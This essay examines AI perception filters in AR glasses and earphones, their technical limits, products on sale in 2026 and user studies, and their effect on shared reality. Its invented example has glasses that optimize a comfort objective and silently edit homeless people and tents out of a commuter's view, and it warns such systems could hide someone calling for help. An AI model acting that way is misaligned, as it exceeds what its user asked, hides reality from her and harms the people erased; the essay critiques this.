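# AI systems that optimize what users perceive, and the erosion of shared reality

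## From ranked feeds to edited perception

A *perception filter* is software that removes, covers, changes or adds things in what a person sees or hears of the physical world, in real time. It can run on glasses, headsets or earphones, or inside a video call. The *wearer* is the person who sees or hears through it. Perception filters combine two older technologies, augmented reality (AR), which adds virtual images or sounds to a person's experience of the physical world, and personalization software, which ranks posts, songs and products for each user of an online service. Artificial intelligence joins the two because it can recognize what is in a scene, generate a convincing replacement for part of it, and learn from the wearer's reactions which version they prefer.

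In an invented example, a commuter walks the same route from the station to her office most weekdays, passing under a railway bridge where a few dozen people live in tents. She wears augmented-reality glasses that track her gaze and pulse. Some months ago she switched on a setting for calmer walks, and she has not thought about it since. The software detects that she tenses up under the bridge and stays calm when she takes another street, so it starts to edit the tents out of her view. She now sees pavement, a brick wall and a few weeds where the tents stand, all in the right light and perspective. The software also removes the people sitting outside the tents. She arrives at work in a better mood and gives the glasses a high rating.

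This software removed the tents because doing so served its *comfort objective*, a training or design goal that rewards a system when its user feels or reports more comfort. Nobody told it to hide homeless people. The people under the bridge have become *edited persons*, people whose face, voice or presence a filter alters in someone else's view. Researchers have worried about similar effects for several years. In *Augmenting People, Places & Media*, O'Hagan, Gugenheimer and colleagues (2023) discuss a scenario from earlier work by Eghtebas and colleagues, in which AR beautifies a wearer's surroundings. They write that the intention may be kind, but the result could be the "removal of poverty from sight", which they consider censorship of a community's real state.

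### Feeds and filters

The feed, a ranked list of posts, articles or videos on a social network or news site, is a familiar example of software that selects what people see. It chooses among reports about the world, so even if it hid every story about homelessness from the commuter, she would still walk past the tents each morning. A perception filter changes first-hand experience, so she might never see the encampment on her own route, even if she read about encampments daily.

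The problem with ranked feeds is usually called the "filter bubble", a term the writer Eli Pariser coined for personalized services that narrow the range of views a person meets. Strecker, Bekavac and colleagues (2025) extend the term to AR in *Change Your Perspective, Widen Your Worldview!* They argue that online personalization affects life in physical places mostly indirectly, by shaping beliefs that then shape behavior. A headset could put its wearer in a *perceptual* filter bubble, which directly changes what the wearer perceives of the surroundings. They acknowledge that critics have found "filter bubble" too vague to test and that studies of its effects disagree. The evidence from feeds is therefore a reason to be cautious about perceptual filters, but it is a weak basis for predicting their effects.

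The analogy also understates how hard a filter could be to notice. A reader who doubts a post about the bridge can ask who wrote it and why, or go there and look. The commuter is already there, but she sees the place through the software and has no unfiltered view beside it for comparison. She can take the glasses off, but an empty pavement gives her no reason to do that or to ask who edited what she sees. *Self++* (2026), a paper on cooperation between people and AI in augmented and virtual reality, describes these systems as filters that act before conscious interpretation begins.

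Feeds also leave things out, and users rarely learn what. But most people who scroll through a feed know that it is a selection from something larger, whereas a street looks complete. Engineers who remove objects from a live view work hard to keep it looking that way. VR & AR Wiki's *Diminished reality* describes a good replacement as one the viewer should not notice. The commuter would at least know that something stood there if the software covered the tents with a gray box instead of replacing them seamlessly.

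Strecker and colleagues write that everyone who shares a physical place can in principle perceive the same unmediated surroundings, and that people rely on this when they talk. The philosopher David Chalmers has imagined that they may one day be unable to, with an Apple Reality, a Facebook Reality and a Google Reality laid over the same streets. Strecker and colleagues think perception could fragment further. Device makers, app developers and advertisers may each control part of what one person sees, and once software adapts the result to personal data, two people with the same app on the same device will most likely perceive different things. They may not realize this, since people expect differences in their feeds but not in their physical surroundings.

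### From mediated to personalized reality

The idea of editing sight is much older than AI. In 1896 the psychologist George Stratton wore glasses that turned his view upside down to study how the brain would adapt. Modern work begins with Steve Mann, an inventor of wearable computers, who used the name "mediated reality" for a report at the MIT Media Lab in 1994. In *Wearable, Tetherless, Computer-Mediated Reality*, Mann (1996) aimed not only to add virtual objects to the world, as ordinary augmented reality does, but also to remove or alter real ones. He built working versions with a head-mounted display, cameras and a computer worn on the body, and tried them out on the bus and while shopping.

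Mann's later article *Mediated Reality* illustrates how this works with a thought experiment. One pane absorbs all the light that falls on it and turns that light into numbers, and a second pane behind it turns numbers back into light. Wired together, the two behave like an ordinary window, but a computer placed between them can change anything that passes through. A present-day *passthrough display* applies the same principle. The headset films the world and shows the wearer the video, and software can change every pixel. A *see-through display* is a pair of glasses that adds light to a direct view of the world. The commuter's glasses would have to work in the passthrough way, or close to it.

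Mann wanted to defend wearers against unwanted advertising. He wrote that billboards steal attention and solitude, and that a "visual filter" could replace an offensive advertisement with a calming picture of a waterfall, just as a Walkman lets its owner drown out piped music. He also foresaw that each user might interpret the same scene differently, but he expected the wearer to be in charge. He built the system on Linux because he could change that software himself, and he compared the computer to prescription glasses, which are fitted to one person and of little use to anyone else.

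The part of his program that removes or hides real things from a person's view became its own research field, *diminished reality*. In the 2000s engineers made pipes in a factory disappear by covering them with pictures of the background taken from other camera positions, which can show what is really behind the pipes. In the 2010s computers became fast enough for live *inpainting*, which fills the place of a removed object with a plausible but invented background. More recent work concerns who chooses the objects to remove and when. The prototype in *A Real-Time Diminished Reality Approach to Privacy in MR Collaboration* (2025) lets headset wearers choose personal belongings to remove from a view they share with a remote colleague. *FocusAdapt* (2026) fits removal to the user's task, after participants asked for a system that stays selective and under the user's control.

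Diminished reality is hard to place in the usual classification of these technologies, a line from the fully real to the fully virtual that Paul Milgram and Fumio Kishino drew in 1994. Saminathan (2026), in *Beyond the 1D Reality-Virtuality Continuum*, points out that AR and diminished reality occupy similar stretches of that line, although one adds information and the other suppresses it. Mann, Furness and colleagues (2018), in *All Reality*, had already proposed a second axis for how strongly a device modifies what is there. Stratton's glasses changed everything the wearer saw without adding anything virtual. The single line would also misplace the commuter's view, which is almost entirely real even though a small patch of virtual brick and weeds hides the most important thing on the street.

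Personal data was the last element to be added, and Strecker, Mayer and Bektaş (2024) named the resulting combination in *Personalized Reality*. For perception filters, the relevant sense of *personalized reality* is a view of the world altered using data about one person. Their own definition is wider and includes purely virtual worlds and every sense. A device manufacturer or an app provider may design the personalized version instead of the user, who then has to trust that company with some control over her surroundings. They also warn that such systems could deplete the common experiences and references that hold a society together.

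Two years later, *Connecting Personalized Realities*, by much the same group (Strecker-Bischoff, Bekavac and colleagues), moved from the single user to a "personalized society", where people mostly get information and deal with one another through personalized systems. The researchers mainly fear that isolated personal perceptions will increasingly replace shared social realities. They also ask whose goals such systems would serve. Feeds largely optimize for time spent and advertising revenue, and if the same goals governed glasses, a company's business model would help decide what people see on a street. Thirty years after Mann designed his filter to keep advertisers out, researchers have to consider filters that advertisers pay for.

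### Three meanings of "shared reality"

*Shared reality* means the facts and experiences that people have in common and can refer to when they talk or make decisions together. The phrase covers at least three things, and the encampment case shows how they differ.

Facts that people agree on are the easiest for a filter to leave intact. The commuter may have read and accepted that several hundred people in her city sleep in tents. If surveyed, she would give the same answer as her neighbors.

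She loses experience in common with other people. A colleague who walks the same route without glasses has passed the tents about two hundred times in a year, has seen their number grow or shrink, and may recognize one or two of the people there. When the two talk about the walk to work, they use the same street names but have seen different things on those streets.

*Common knowledge* is what everyone knows, knows that others know, and so on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) illustrates it with a class whose teacher will be late. Every student may know this privately and still believe that nobody else does. Once one of them says it aloud, each knows that all the others know. An encampment on a public street has a similar effect, because passers-by see the tents and see one another seeing them. If some passers-by might be wearing filters, even those without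 filters can no longer be sure that the others see the tents.

Psychologists use "shared reality" in yet another sense. *Shared Reality* (Echterhoff, Higgins and Levine, 2009) defines it as the experience of having an inner state, such as a belief or a feeling, in common with someone else. The definition has four conditions: people must have inner states in common, not only outward behavior; those states must be about something, such as a new colleague or a political party; the match must come from the right kind of motive; and the person must feel a successful connection with the other's mind. Echterhoff and colleagues don't require accuracy, and they explicitly use "reality" to mean what people experience as real, whether or not an outside observer could confirm it. They also say that people sometimes prefer less accurate knowledge if it gives them a stronger sense of knowing.

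Two friends with the same filter could therefore agree that the spot under the bridge is pleasant and satisfy all four conditions. They would fully feel that they shared a world, even though the street they saw does not exist. With different filters, even that feeling becomes fragile. Echterhoff and colleagues list following a person's gaze or pointing finger among the ways people work out what that person is reacting to. If the colleague pointed at the tents, the commuter would see only a bare wall.

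### Selective perception without a filter

People already missed things before software intervened. Strecker and colleagues stress that perception differs from one person to the next, through color blindness or hearing loss, and that honest observers standing in different places can disagree about the same object, whose shadow may be a triangle from one side and a circle from the other. People have also long limited what they see and hear on purpose, with the sunglasses, earplugs and baseball cap brims that Mann and colleagues mention. Even without special glasses, the commuter might well look at her phone while passing under the bridge.

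But someone who looks away has usually noticed something first, and can look back. That is the main reason to treat filters as a separate problem. It has limits, because habit can make a person stop noticing tents as thoroughly as software could. How much a filter would add to ordinary inattention is an empirical question, and no study has yet followed people who wore one for months on their own streets.

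Few people own a device that could edit a street in this way. In 2023, O'Hagan and colleagues described everyday AR as a future still to be realized, and in 2024 Strecker, Mayer and Bektaş wrote that personalized realities existed only as visions. By July 2026, Strecker-Bischoff and colleagues saw a basic form of the personalized society emerging, since glasses with an AI assistant or a small display had come to look much like prescription glasses. According to the VR & AR Wiki, consumer headsets do not yet routinely let users delete any chosen object from a live view, which is the feature that would matter most to the people under the bridge.

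## How glasses and earphones alter what reaches the senses

To hide the tents under the bridge, the commuter's glasses would have to film the street, find the tents in the picture, follow them as she walks, determine whether to change them, create a replacement and display it in the right place. They would have to repeat this for every new picture, about twenty times a second or more. Engineers have built each of these steps, but it is hard to run them together quickly enough on something a person would wear to work.

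### From the camera to the eye

*Towards Immersive Diminished Reality* (Chen, 2025) describes software that removes objects from view on two headsets, Microsoft's HoloLens 2 and Apple's Vision Pro. On the HoloLens, the replacement images appeared slightly out of place because the camera films from a different position than the wearer's eyes. Headset makers also restrict access to the camera images, so for now they largely control who can write perception filters for their devices. Apple gives raw images only to developers with an enterprise license, so Chen had to stream the Vision Pro's screen to a Mac and send the images back, which added delay.

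Software then has to identify what is in the picture and mark which pixels belong to each object, a step called *segmentation*. Chen's program needs only one point on an object to return its outline. *A Real-Time Diminished Reality Approach to Privacy in MR Collaboration* uses a detector called YOLO, which finds all the objects in a picture in a single pass through a neural network. An older kind of detector examined many candidate regions one at a time, which was too slow for live use. If the outline is too tight, a fringe of tent fabric stays visible in front of the brick wall. If the software misses a tent for a frame or two, the commuter sees it flicker back into view. A more dangerous error would be to treat a cyclist passing in front of the tents as part of the encampment, because the commuter would then see empty pavement where there is a moving bicycle.

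The software must also follow each object as the wearer and the object move. Chen's Vision Pro version recognized objects from three-dimensional scans made beforehand, so it did not lose them when they turned. But it could remove only the toy figure, computer mouse and phone that Chen had scanned. It attached the replacement picture to a surface in the room instead of a spot on the screen, which helps keep the picture in place while the head moves. Delay still matters when other things move. Chen's HoloLens version updated about every half second, in which time a cyclist riding at 5 meters per second covers 2.5 meters. On the Vision Pro, segmentation and inpainting together took less than 100 milliseconds, in which time the same cyclist covers less than half a meter.

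In these prototypes a person chooses what disappears, whereas the commuter's glasses would choose for her. Unlike the other mistakes, mistakes in choosing what to remove leave no visual trace. If her pulse rises when she sees a man shouting for help, the software could remove him from her view seamlessly.

Once the software has selected an object, an inpainting model has to fill the hole. This step takes the most computation, and Chen saved time by sending only the masked part of each picture through the model, a compressed version of a network with 51 million parameters. The systems described in *A Real-Time Diminished Reality Approach to Privacy in MR Collaboration* largely trade quality against speed. In 2010 a system by Herling and Broll reached about 30 frames per second at 480 × 360 pixels, but its results were acceptable only for small holes, simple flat scenes and mild camera motion.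 A 2022 model produced much better-looking results but managed fewer than 5 frames per second. The 2025 prototype ran at more than 20 frames per second at 1280 × 720, though it still produced ghosting and visible flaws in the middle of large filled areas, such as the space left by removing a row of tents seen from a few meters away.

An invented background can also look convincing but be wrong. If the tents hide a doorway or a flight of steps, the model may show solid brick there. Some systems reduce this problem by storing earlier frames and using them to restore parts of the wall that were visible a moment ago. One 2022 system builds a three-dimensional model as the camera moves and gradually replaces the invented parts with real views, but it is too complex to run live. None of these methods helps with something the camera has never filmed. The tents are also still there, so a wearer who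 trusts the picture can walk into one.

Chen collected 98 edited pictures and had GPT-4o, an AI model that can interpret images, rate how well the edited region blended in, from 1 to 5. The phone averaged 3.60, the mouse 2.95 and the toy figure 2.85. In three of the phone pictures, it detected nothing wrong. These results are encouraging for the engineering, but no people rated the pictures, and still pictures cannot show flicker or lag. A person who moves her head and sees with two eyes has many more chances to notice an edit.

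### Why see-through glasses cannot make things darker

Chen's HoloLens version had a more basic problem. The HoloLens is a see-through display, and wherever the replacement picture was dark, the object showed through it. This follows from a simple equation:

light at the eye = *t* × world light + display light

Here *t* is the fraction of outside light that the lens lets through, between 0 and 1, and display light cannot be negative.

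Suppose a pale tent has a brightness of 1,000 nits (the standard unit of screen brightness), and the commuter's glasses are meant to replace it with an image of the shaded brick wall, at 200 nits. Her lenses let through 80% of the light, so the real wall on either side of the tent reaches her eye at 0.8 × 200 = 160 nits, and the patch over the tent must match it. But the tent alone delivers 0.8 × 1,000 = 800 nits. The display would have to contribute −640 nits, which is impossible because a display can only add light.

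Tinted lenses don't solve this. At 20% transmission, the wall reaches the eye at 40 nits and the tent at 200, so the display would need to supply −160 nits to make the tent match the wall. In general, the display must supply *t* × (wall − tent), where *t* is the fraction of light the lens transmits. This is negative whenever the tent is brighter than the wall, however dark the lens. The same rule applies to each color separately, so if the tent is orange and the wall gray, an orange tinge can remain even when the overall brightness matches.

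Tinted lenses do help when the display has to make a dark object look bright. With lenses that transmit 80% of light, replacing a dark tent of 100 nits with a sunlit wall of 3,000 nits would require 0.8 × 2,900 = 2,320 nits from the display. The glasses maker XREAL lists a peak brightness of 1,050 nits for its Aura model. At 20% transmission, the requirement falls to 580 nits, which such a display could produce, but the lenses would darken the whole street.

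A passthrough display blocks all outside light, so *t* is zero and the first term vanishes. The headset shows both the filmed wall and the patch at 160 nits, so none of the tent shows through. This is why Chen switched to the Vision Pro, and why the commuter would need a passthrough display on any day when the tents were brighter than the wall.

See-through glasses can still hide something by covering it with a brighter shape. In 2025 Stijn Spanhove, a Belgian software developer, demonstrated an advertisement blocker on an earlier, developer-only version of Snap's AR glasses. Google's Gemini model recognized advertisements in the wearer's surroundings, and the glasses drew red rectangles over them. The blocker resembled the visual filter that Mann had proposed in the 1990s, except that it did not replace the advertisement with a waterfall. A red rectangle can obscure a poster but cannot make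 it look like bare wall, so the wearer still knows where an advertisement hangs. This optical limit is useful to anyone worried about edits that wearers cannot detect.

Researchers are trying to overcome this limitation with lenses that dim separately at each point, which would give every part of the view its own value of *t*. *Artificial Blur Effect for Optical See-through Near-Eye Displays* (2025) cites several prototypes, including *Light Attenuation Display* (2019) and a 2023 add-on that lets off-the-shelf AR headsets block light. But a mask so close to the eye is badly out of focus. *Smart Dimming Sunglasses for Photophobia Using Spatial Light Modulator* (2023), which describes glasses for people whose eyes are oversensitive to light, explains the resulting trade-off. A dark patch that matches the outline of a lamp blocks too little of its light, while a patch large enough to block all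 of it also darkens the surroundings. The designers calculate a compromise. That may suit someone who wants relief from glare, but a soft dark smudge around each tent would reveal the edit.

### Restyling live video

Software can now regenerate the entire picture instead of patching one object. In July 2025 Decart, an AI video company, released MirageLSD, a model that turns live video into any style a user describes. It generates each new frame from the latest camera image, the user's written instruction and the last few frames it produced. Because the model reuses its own output, small mistakes can accumulate until they ruin the picture, a problem that had limited earlier video models to 20 or 30 seconds. Decart's engineers trained the model on deliberately damaged frames to teach it to correct such mistakes, and they say it can now run indefinitely.

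The Decoder's *Decart launches MirageLSD, an AI model that transforms live video feeds* gives the model's speed as 20 frames per second at 768 × 432 pixels, while Decart says 24. Users could turn a street into a medieval village but had little control over single objects, and could not reliably change one tent without altering the next. Decart also acknowledges that extreme style changes occasionally distort objects' shape or layout. This hardly matters in a game, but someone walking through a restyled street needs to see the curb where it actually is.

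Figures for the delay range from 40 milliseconds to one second, depending largely on how much of the process they include. Decart says the model generates each frame in under 40 milliseconds. On its product page, *Mirage LSD*, the company repeats that figure but promises responses within 100 milliseconds to developers who use the model over the internet. PetaPixel's *Mirage is the World's First AI Video That Can Transform Live Footage* (2025) cites the company as giving a processing delay of about 100 milliseconds per frame. The lower figure probably covers only the model's own computation, while the higher one probably includes some of the steps around it.

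A headset adds further steps. Decart's own app for the Meta Quest 3 takes video from the headset's camera, compresses it, sends it to Decart's servers, receives the altered video and displays it (Ashdot, 2025, *DecartXR*). The app offers 61 ready-made styles for places and 15 for people, and users can speak their own instructions. Ashdot puts the total delay below 200 milliseconds. Meta lets apps use only one of the two front cameras, so the altered video lacks depth and appears as a flat rectangle floating in the wearer's view.

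UploadVR's *Decart XR Is An Intriguing But Primitive Attempt At Reskinning Your View* reports that in an independent test in the UK, the picture pulsed, warped and lagged about a second behind head movements. The reviewer compared it to somebody holding up a giant tablet. Distance to the servers or a slow connection may explain some of the gap between this delay and Decart's lower figure, but a person walking through traffic experiences the full delay whatever its cause. Because the video is processed on servers, the company also receives everything the headset films, including the faces of people who have never heard of it.

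Decart (2026) lists three releases of its newer model, Lucy, during the year: version 2 in January, 2.5 in July and 2.6 in November. Version 2, according to *Introducing Lucy 2*, produces full high-definition (1080p) video at 30 frames per second and can swap one person for another. *Lucy 2.5* describes the feature most relevant to the tents: users can remove an object from a live stream with a written instruction, and the model rebuilds the background and keeps it consistent over time. The model also uses a snapshot of its own output from early in each stream as a reference, so an edit made in the first seconds is still there minutes later, though an error in the snapshot could presumably last just as long.

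MirageLSD's weak control over objects was therefore an obstacle for about a year. The remaining obstacles are mostly in the headset: camera access, the connection, and the need for two matching pictures with depth instead of one flat stream. A video call has none of these obstacles. The other person already appears as a flat picture on a screen, and the viewer never receives the unedited scene. Convincing edits of people's faces and surroundings are likely to spread in calls before they spread on the street.

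### Glasses on sale in late 2026

Snap's Specs, which began shipping on December 3, 2026, are the consumer device closest in form to the commuter's glasses. They cost $2,195 in the United States, and Snap's *Introducing SPECS Augmented Reality Glasses* (2026) describes a self-contained computer of 132 or 136 grams with see-through lenses that tint within ten seconds. The display covers 51 degrees of the wearer's view. At 10 meters, that is a strip about 9.5 meters long, so a longer row of tents would extend beyond it. Pero (2026), in *Snap Specs Hands-On*, compares this with 110 degrees on the Quest 3, and had trouble finding virtual dominoes outside the display's field of view.

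Battery life is a tighter limit. Snap quotes up to four hours of mixed use, but GeekRadar's *Snap SPECS start shipping. Continuous AR lasts about an hour* (2026) explains that this includes time spent only listening to audio. With continuous AR, the official figure is just under an hour, and a reviewer at Tom's Guide got 45 to 50 minutes. A filter meant to run throughout the wearer's waking hours would therefore drain the battery in about an hour.

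XREAL's Aura, which went on sale in October, has a wider view of 70 degrees. It weighs less than 95 grams because its battery and main processor are in a separate box that the wearer carries, connected by a cable. Sood (2026), in *XREAL Aura brings Android XR and Gemini to your eyes*, gives a discounted launch price of $1,099, and Moon (2026), in *Xreal's Aura Android XR smartglasses will cost you at least $1,279*, gives the regular price. Barr (2026), in *In the Race for the Dorkiest AR Glasses*, tried both products one after the other and noticed the wider view immediately. He expects people to wear such glasses mostly at home or on planes. The less ambitious Meta Ray-Ban Display has a 600 × 600 pixel screen in the corner of one lens, which suits messages and directions but could not cover the wearer's view of a street. Mehta (2026), in *XREAL makes the Aura XR glasses official*, reported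 that Google plans glasses with built-in displays for 2027.

The manufacturers advertise delays of 7 milliseconds for Specs and 3 for Aura. These figures describe how fast the glasses redraw an existing virtual object when the head moves. They do not include the time needed to recognize a tent or generate a wall, so a patch could stay in the right place while showing a scene that is already out of date.

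None of these products edits people or objects out of the wearer's view, and Snap writes that Specs "aren't designed to replace the world". But they already have some of the capabilities needed to do so. A wearer of Aura can share her view with Gemini and have it highlight relevant things around her. *Snap SPECS can work and play* (Diaz, 2026) describes an AI platform for Specs that "anticipates" what the wearer needs. Software that selects what to highlight without waiting for a request already performs the decision step of the pipeline, and it could select what to cover in the same way.

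### Editing sound

Earphones escape the limit that holds back see-through glasses. Sound is a rapid rise and fall of air pressure, so a small speaker can push when the outside noise pulls. The corresponding equation is

sound at the ear = leakage × outside sound + speaker sound

and here the last term can be negative. A noise-canceling earphone measures the incoming sound with a microphone and plays its mirror image, and the two largely cancel.

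Noise cancellation depends on precise timing. If the mirror image of a pure tone of frequency *f* arrives τ seconds late, the fraction of the sound that remains is 2 sin(π*f*τ). With a delay of a tenth of a millisecond, about 6% of a low hum at 100 hertz remains. At 1,000 hertz, in the range of speech, 62% remains, and at 2,000 hertz the sound is 18% stronger than the original. Noise cancellation therefore works best against low sounds such as engines and ventilation. For higher sounds, earphones depend more on the physical seal of the ear tip.

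*Selective hearing* lets a listener keep some sounds while suppressing others. The earphones block as much outside sound as they can, while a neural network separates the microphone signal into its sources and plays back only the chosen ones. This is the audio equivalent of a passthrough display. A group at the University of Washington presented a prototype in 2023 that let wearers choose among 20 kinds of sound, such as sirens, birdsong or crying babies. In 2024 the group presented headphones that isolate one person's voice. The wearer looks at the speaker for a few seconds and presses a button, and the headphones then play that voice and suppress others, even after the wearer looks away. The software must process each snippet of sound in about a hundredth of a second, because a longer delay would put the voice noticeably out of sync with the speaker's lips.

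The audio pipeline can fail much as the visual one does. If the network mistakes a siren for music, the wearer misses a warning. If the seal leaks, the wearer hears a faint direct version of a sound and then the processed one. The commuter could in principle use such headphones to keep traffic noise and birdsong but remove every human voice under the bridge, including one addressed to her.

Software can also alter a voice without removing it. In 2024 the Japanese telecommunications company SoftBank announced a system that softens the voices of angry callers before call-center workers hear them. The system, trained on recordings of actors who spoke the same phrases with different emotions, changes pitch and intonation but not the words. SoftBank chose to leave in a little of the anger so that workers could still tell that a caller was upset. As in a video call, none of the original voice reaches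 the worker directly, so the worker cannot take off an earphone to check the processed version against it.

### What works and what does not

| What the technology does | State in December 2026 | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Cancels steady noise | On sale in many earphones | Weak against higher sounds |
| Adds graphics to a direct view | On sale: Snap Specs, XREAL Aura | Cannot darken a chosen object; 51 or 70 degrees of view |
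| Shows messages and directions | On sale: Meta Ray-Ban Display | Small screen in one lens |
| Swaps people and removes objects in live video | Released: Decart's Lucy models | Quality figures come from the company; not built into glasses |
| Restyles a headset wearer's view | Demonstration: free Quest 3 app | Flat rectangle; about a second of delay in UploadVR's test |
| Removes objects from a headset wearer's view | Demonstration: Chen's Vision Pro software | Only small objects scanned in advance |
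| Covers advertisements on the street | Demonstration: Spanhove's 2025 prototype | Visible rectangles, no seamless removal |
| Keeps chosen sounds or one speaker | Demonstration: University of Washington prototypes | Errors in separating sounds; leakage |
| Softens angry voices on the phone | Announced by SoftBank in 2024 | Works only where software carries the call |
| Replaces a bright object with a darker background in see-through glasses | Not possible with the glasses on sale; laboratory prototypes can dim parts of the view | Blurred edges of the dimmed area |
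| Removes any chosen person or object from a whole street, seamlessly and all day | Not yet possible | Delay, unknown backgrounds, camera access and battery life |

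## What wearers gain when things are removed from view

No device on sale can remove chosen objects from a wearer's view of a street, so researchers have had to simulate this to study whether people would benefit. Some showed people virtual rooms in which any object could vanish. Others compared cluttered rooms with tidy ones, or made small edits, such as warmer light, in a passthrough headset. People mostly liked the results, but they were choosy about what should disappear.

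### Clearing away clutter

*Towards Understanding Diminished Reality* (Cheng, Yin and colleagues, 2022) reports two experiments in virtual reality. In the first, 16 people tried removing things from view in four situations: tidying a desk, finding a book in a library, hiding a phone screen from strangers in a coffee shop, and guiding a student through a circuit by hiding parts not yet needed. They could switch among seven effects and adjust the strength of each. An object could become transparent, with or without an outline, blur, shrink, or lose color, contrast or general conspicuousness.

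Participants rated transparency and outlines most effective. They liked the outline because it kept them aware of what the software had hidden. They found removal least comfortable and least effective for the messy desk, probably because the experimenters had decided what counted as clutter. Fourteen of the 16 worried about bumping into things they could not see.

In the second experiment, 12 people did one-minute tasks in a virtual apartment and a virtual office. They either copied a block structure from a photo or watched a video while monitoring two other windows for notifications. Each person worked with nothing hidden, with everything irrelevant hidden, and with their own selection of objects altered. They chose to alter about 30% of the objects on average, though individuals differed widely. They rated their own selection higher than the other two setups for comfort and for how well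 they thought they had performed.

This result supports letting people control what is removed more than it supports removal itself. Someone who can choose what to hide can also hide nothing or everything, so the setting they choose should suit them at least as well as either extreme. Cheng and colleagues also told participants to maximize their comfort when choosing. They report only how well participants believed they had done, not whether anyone copied the blocks more accurately or caught more notifications.

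Participants hid fewer objects within reach when they had to move their hands, and several reasoned that knocking over a cup would be worse than knocking over a pack of tissues. With everything hidden, one participant felt stranded in "a liminal space". Half the group left the people in the office entirely visible, and only two participants made anyone fully transparent. One participant imagined an invisible colleague asking a question, "a disembodied voice coming out of the void". The commuter's glasses removed people without giving her a choice, but few of these participants removed anyone when they could decide for themselves.

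*FocusAdapt*, the 2026 system that fits removal to the user's task, began with a timed experiment. Twenty-four people arranged a room and assembled blocks while a headset tracked their eyes. The cluttered room contained 16 irrelevant objects, and the cluttered block set contained 13 irrelevant blocks. The clear version contained only what people needed. For a partly cleared version, the researchers removed five distractors, chosen for each person based on how long they had looked at each one.

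Participants finished faster and reported less mental demand in the fully and partly cleared versions than in the cluttered one. The eye-tracking results were less consistent. Clearing everything increased the share of time participants spent looking at relevant objects in four subtasks, while partial clearing did so in only one.

The partly cleared version always came last, because the researchers needed the earlier gaze data to decide what to remove. By then everyone had done each task twice, so practice alone could have made them faster. The comparison of full clutter with none is sounder, since the researchers varied the order of those two versions. The experiment is good evidence that clutter slows people down and makes tasks take more effort, but weak evidence that removing about a third of it works as well as removing it all.

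In interviews, participants said some irrelevant objects were worth keeping because these objects helped them stay oriented, reminded them of something, or mattered to them personally. The researchers then built software that hides objects it predicts will attract strong attention but have little relevance to the task. They report no user test of this software. The rule makes sense at a workbench, but under the railway bridge it would hide the tents, which draw the commuter's eye and have nothing to do with getting to work.

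People whose attention wanders easily may gain more from removal. Noh, Safikhani and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Diminished Reality for Attention Support*, note that attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) affects an estimated 2–8% of university students, who fail courses and drop out more often than their peers. In diaries, interviews and design sessions, 15 students with ADHD described a persistent gap between what they meant to focus on and what they did focus on, as well as cases that hiding things from sight would not reliably solve. When experimenters used an AR headset to hide a nearby phone, the effect on people's performance in cognitive tasks was similar to that of physically removing it, although a hidden phone can still distract people by ringing.

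Filters might also help people act on their intentions when they shop. Visualisation Lab's *Diminished reality book chapter published* (2026) describes a headset application for supermarkets that blurs, fades or hides less sustainable products. The researchers interviewed 25 people and concluded that the application could help shoppers decide, provided that it was personalized and technically robust. Strecker and colleagues built a similar system, ShoppingCoach, which uses a shopper's past purchases to rate which foods are unhealthy for them and makes those foods less visible. A shopper who wants to eat less chocolate may be glad of such a filter even if hiding the chocolate makes the trip less enjoyable.

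### Sights that cause discomfort or pain

In *Visual Noise Cancellation* (2024), Hong, Langlotz and colleagues asked what people would cancel if glasses could do for sight what noise-canceling headphones do for sound. In four workshops, 17 people produced almost 120 examples. Many involved light, such as sun glare, oncoming headlights, flickering tubes and the cold light of hospitals. Others involved movement, such as birds that suddenly move and people walking around while someone is trying to study. Advertisements came up in three of the four workshops. Participants also listed road signs, prices ending in .99, violence, and "attractive/controversial people".

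Hong and colleagues sorted the examples by the physical property that makes a sight unpleasant, which could be the color or intensity of the light, change over time, or shape or position. This works well for glare and flicker, but they also list "controversial faces" as spatial noise, together with shadows and advertisements. The light reflected from a controversial face doesn't make it harder to look at than any other face; the viewer objects to the person. A request to soften harsh light can therefore end up in the same category as a request to hide someone.

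The researchers then built four edits into a passthrough headset and showed them to 13 people. One edit shifted cold white light toward the color of an incandescent bulb. Twelve of the 13 preferred the warmer version, although only six had called the cold light a source of noise. All 13 liked another edit, which faded the edges of their view while they looked at a wall of 16 vivid pictures. Across the four scenes, there were ten cases in which someone preferred the edited version even though the original had not disturbed them. A system that learned from such preferences could therefore change far more than people had asked it to.

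The other two edits worked less well. Dimming a bicycle's headlight helped only a few people, partly because the headset's screen could not reproduce the full glare. The software also made a blinking red bicycle light seem to stay on by filling in the dark intervals. Ten people had found the blinking distracting, but seven preferred it to the edited version, in which the red patch drifted whenever they moved their heads quickly. Participants also pointed out that a bicycle light blinks for safety.

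For some people these sights are much worse than distracting. *Visual sensory experiences from the viewpoint of autistic adults* reports on focus groups with 18 people who described being oversensitive to light, motion, patterns and particular colors. In *Exploring diminished reality (DR) spaces to augment the attention of individuals with autism*, Fjeld and Kunz propose filtering for people who are badly affected by constantly changing surroundings. Mann, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing Technology for Humanity and Earth (+Water+Air)*, suggest AI glasses that give such people a simplified view of an overwhelming world. Neither paper supplies evidence that such a filter works.

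Autistic people also want to control more than what they see. The University of South Australia (UniSA, 2025) reports that respondents to a survey on sensory rooms consistently wanted to control the noise, the temperature and who was allowed in. Glasses could hide an unwelcome visitor but couldn't keep that person out of the room.

Migraine often makes people oversensitive to light, and one of Hong and colleagues' participants said that the blinking lamp could trigger an attack. Flicker can also cause seizures in people with photosensitive epilepsy. A filter that reliably removed it would be a medical aid, and few people would object that it distorted reality. But it would have to act before the first flashes reached the eye, and the bicycle-light edit could start correcting flicker only after detecting it in earlier frames.

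Software can also remove things to help a person see more. *NavSight in the Wild* (2026) describes a phone application that helps people with low vision find their way outdoors. It can make an important object stand out by outlining, coloring or brightening it, or by darkening the background or removing the background's color. It can also make the object flash, because flashing attracts the attention of people with severe low vision. But most people in Hong and colleagues' study found a blinking light distracting. A signal that helps one person can bother another, which is a good argument for personal filters.

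The need is just as real for people with phobias or trauma, but the right design is less obvious. Someone who avoids parks because of a frightening encounter with a dog might go back if the glasses blurred the dogs. But avoidance tends to prolong fear, and standard treatment for phobias gradually exposes patients to what they fear. A filter could support that treatment by first showing a dog as a vague gray shape, then making it clearer from week to week. If the filter hid every dog indefinitely, it could keep the patient from recovering, and she would not see a dog that was about to bite.

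Some of the software used by content moderators, who review reported posts for online platforms, is a good model. It shows disturbing pictures blurred or in gray and lets moderators reveal only as much as they need to make a decision. They know that something is there and roughly what it is, and they can undo the edit at any moment. The blur also lets them continue to deal with the material, whereas the commuter's filter means she never has to deal with the encampment.

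### Shielding people so that they can take part

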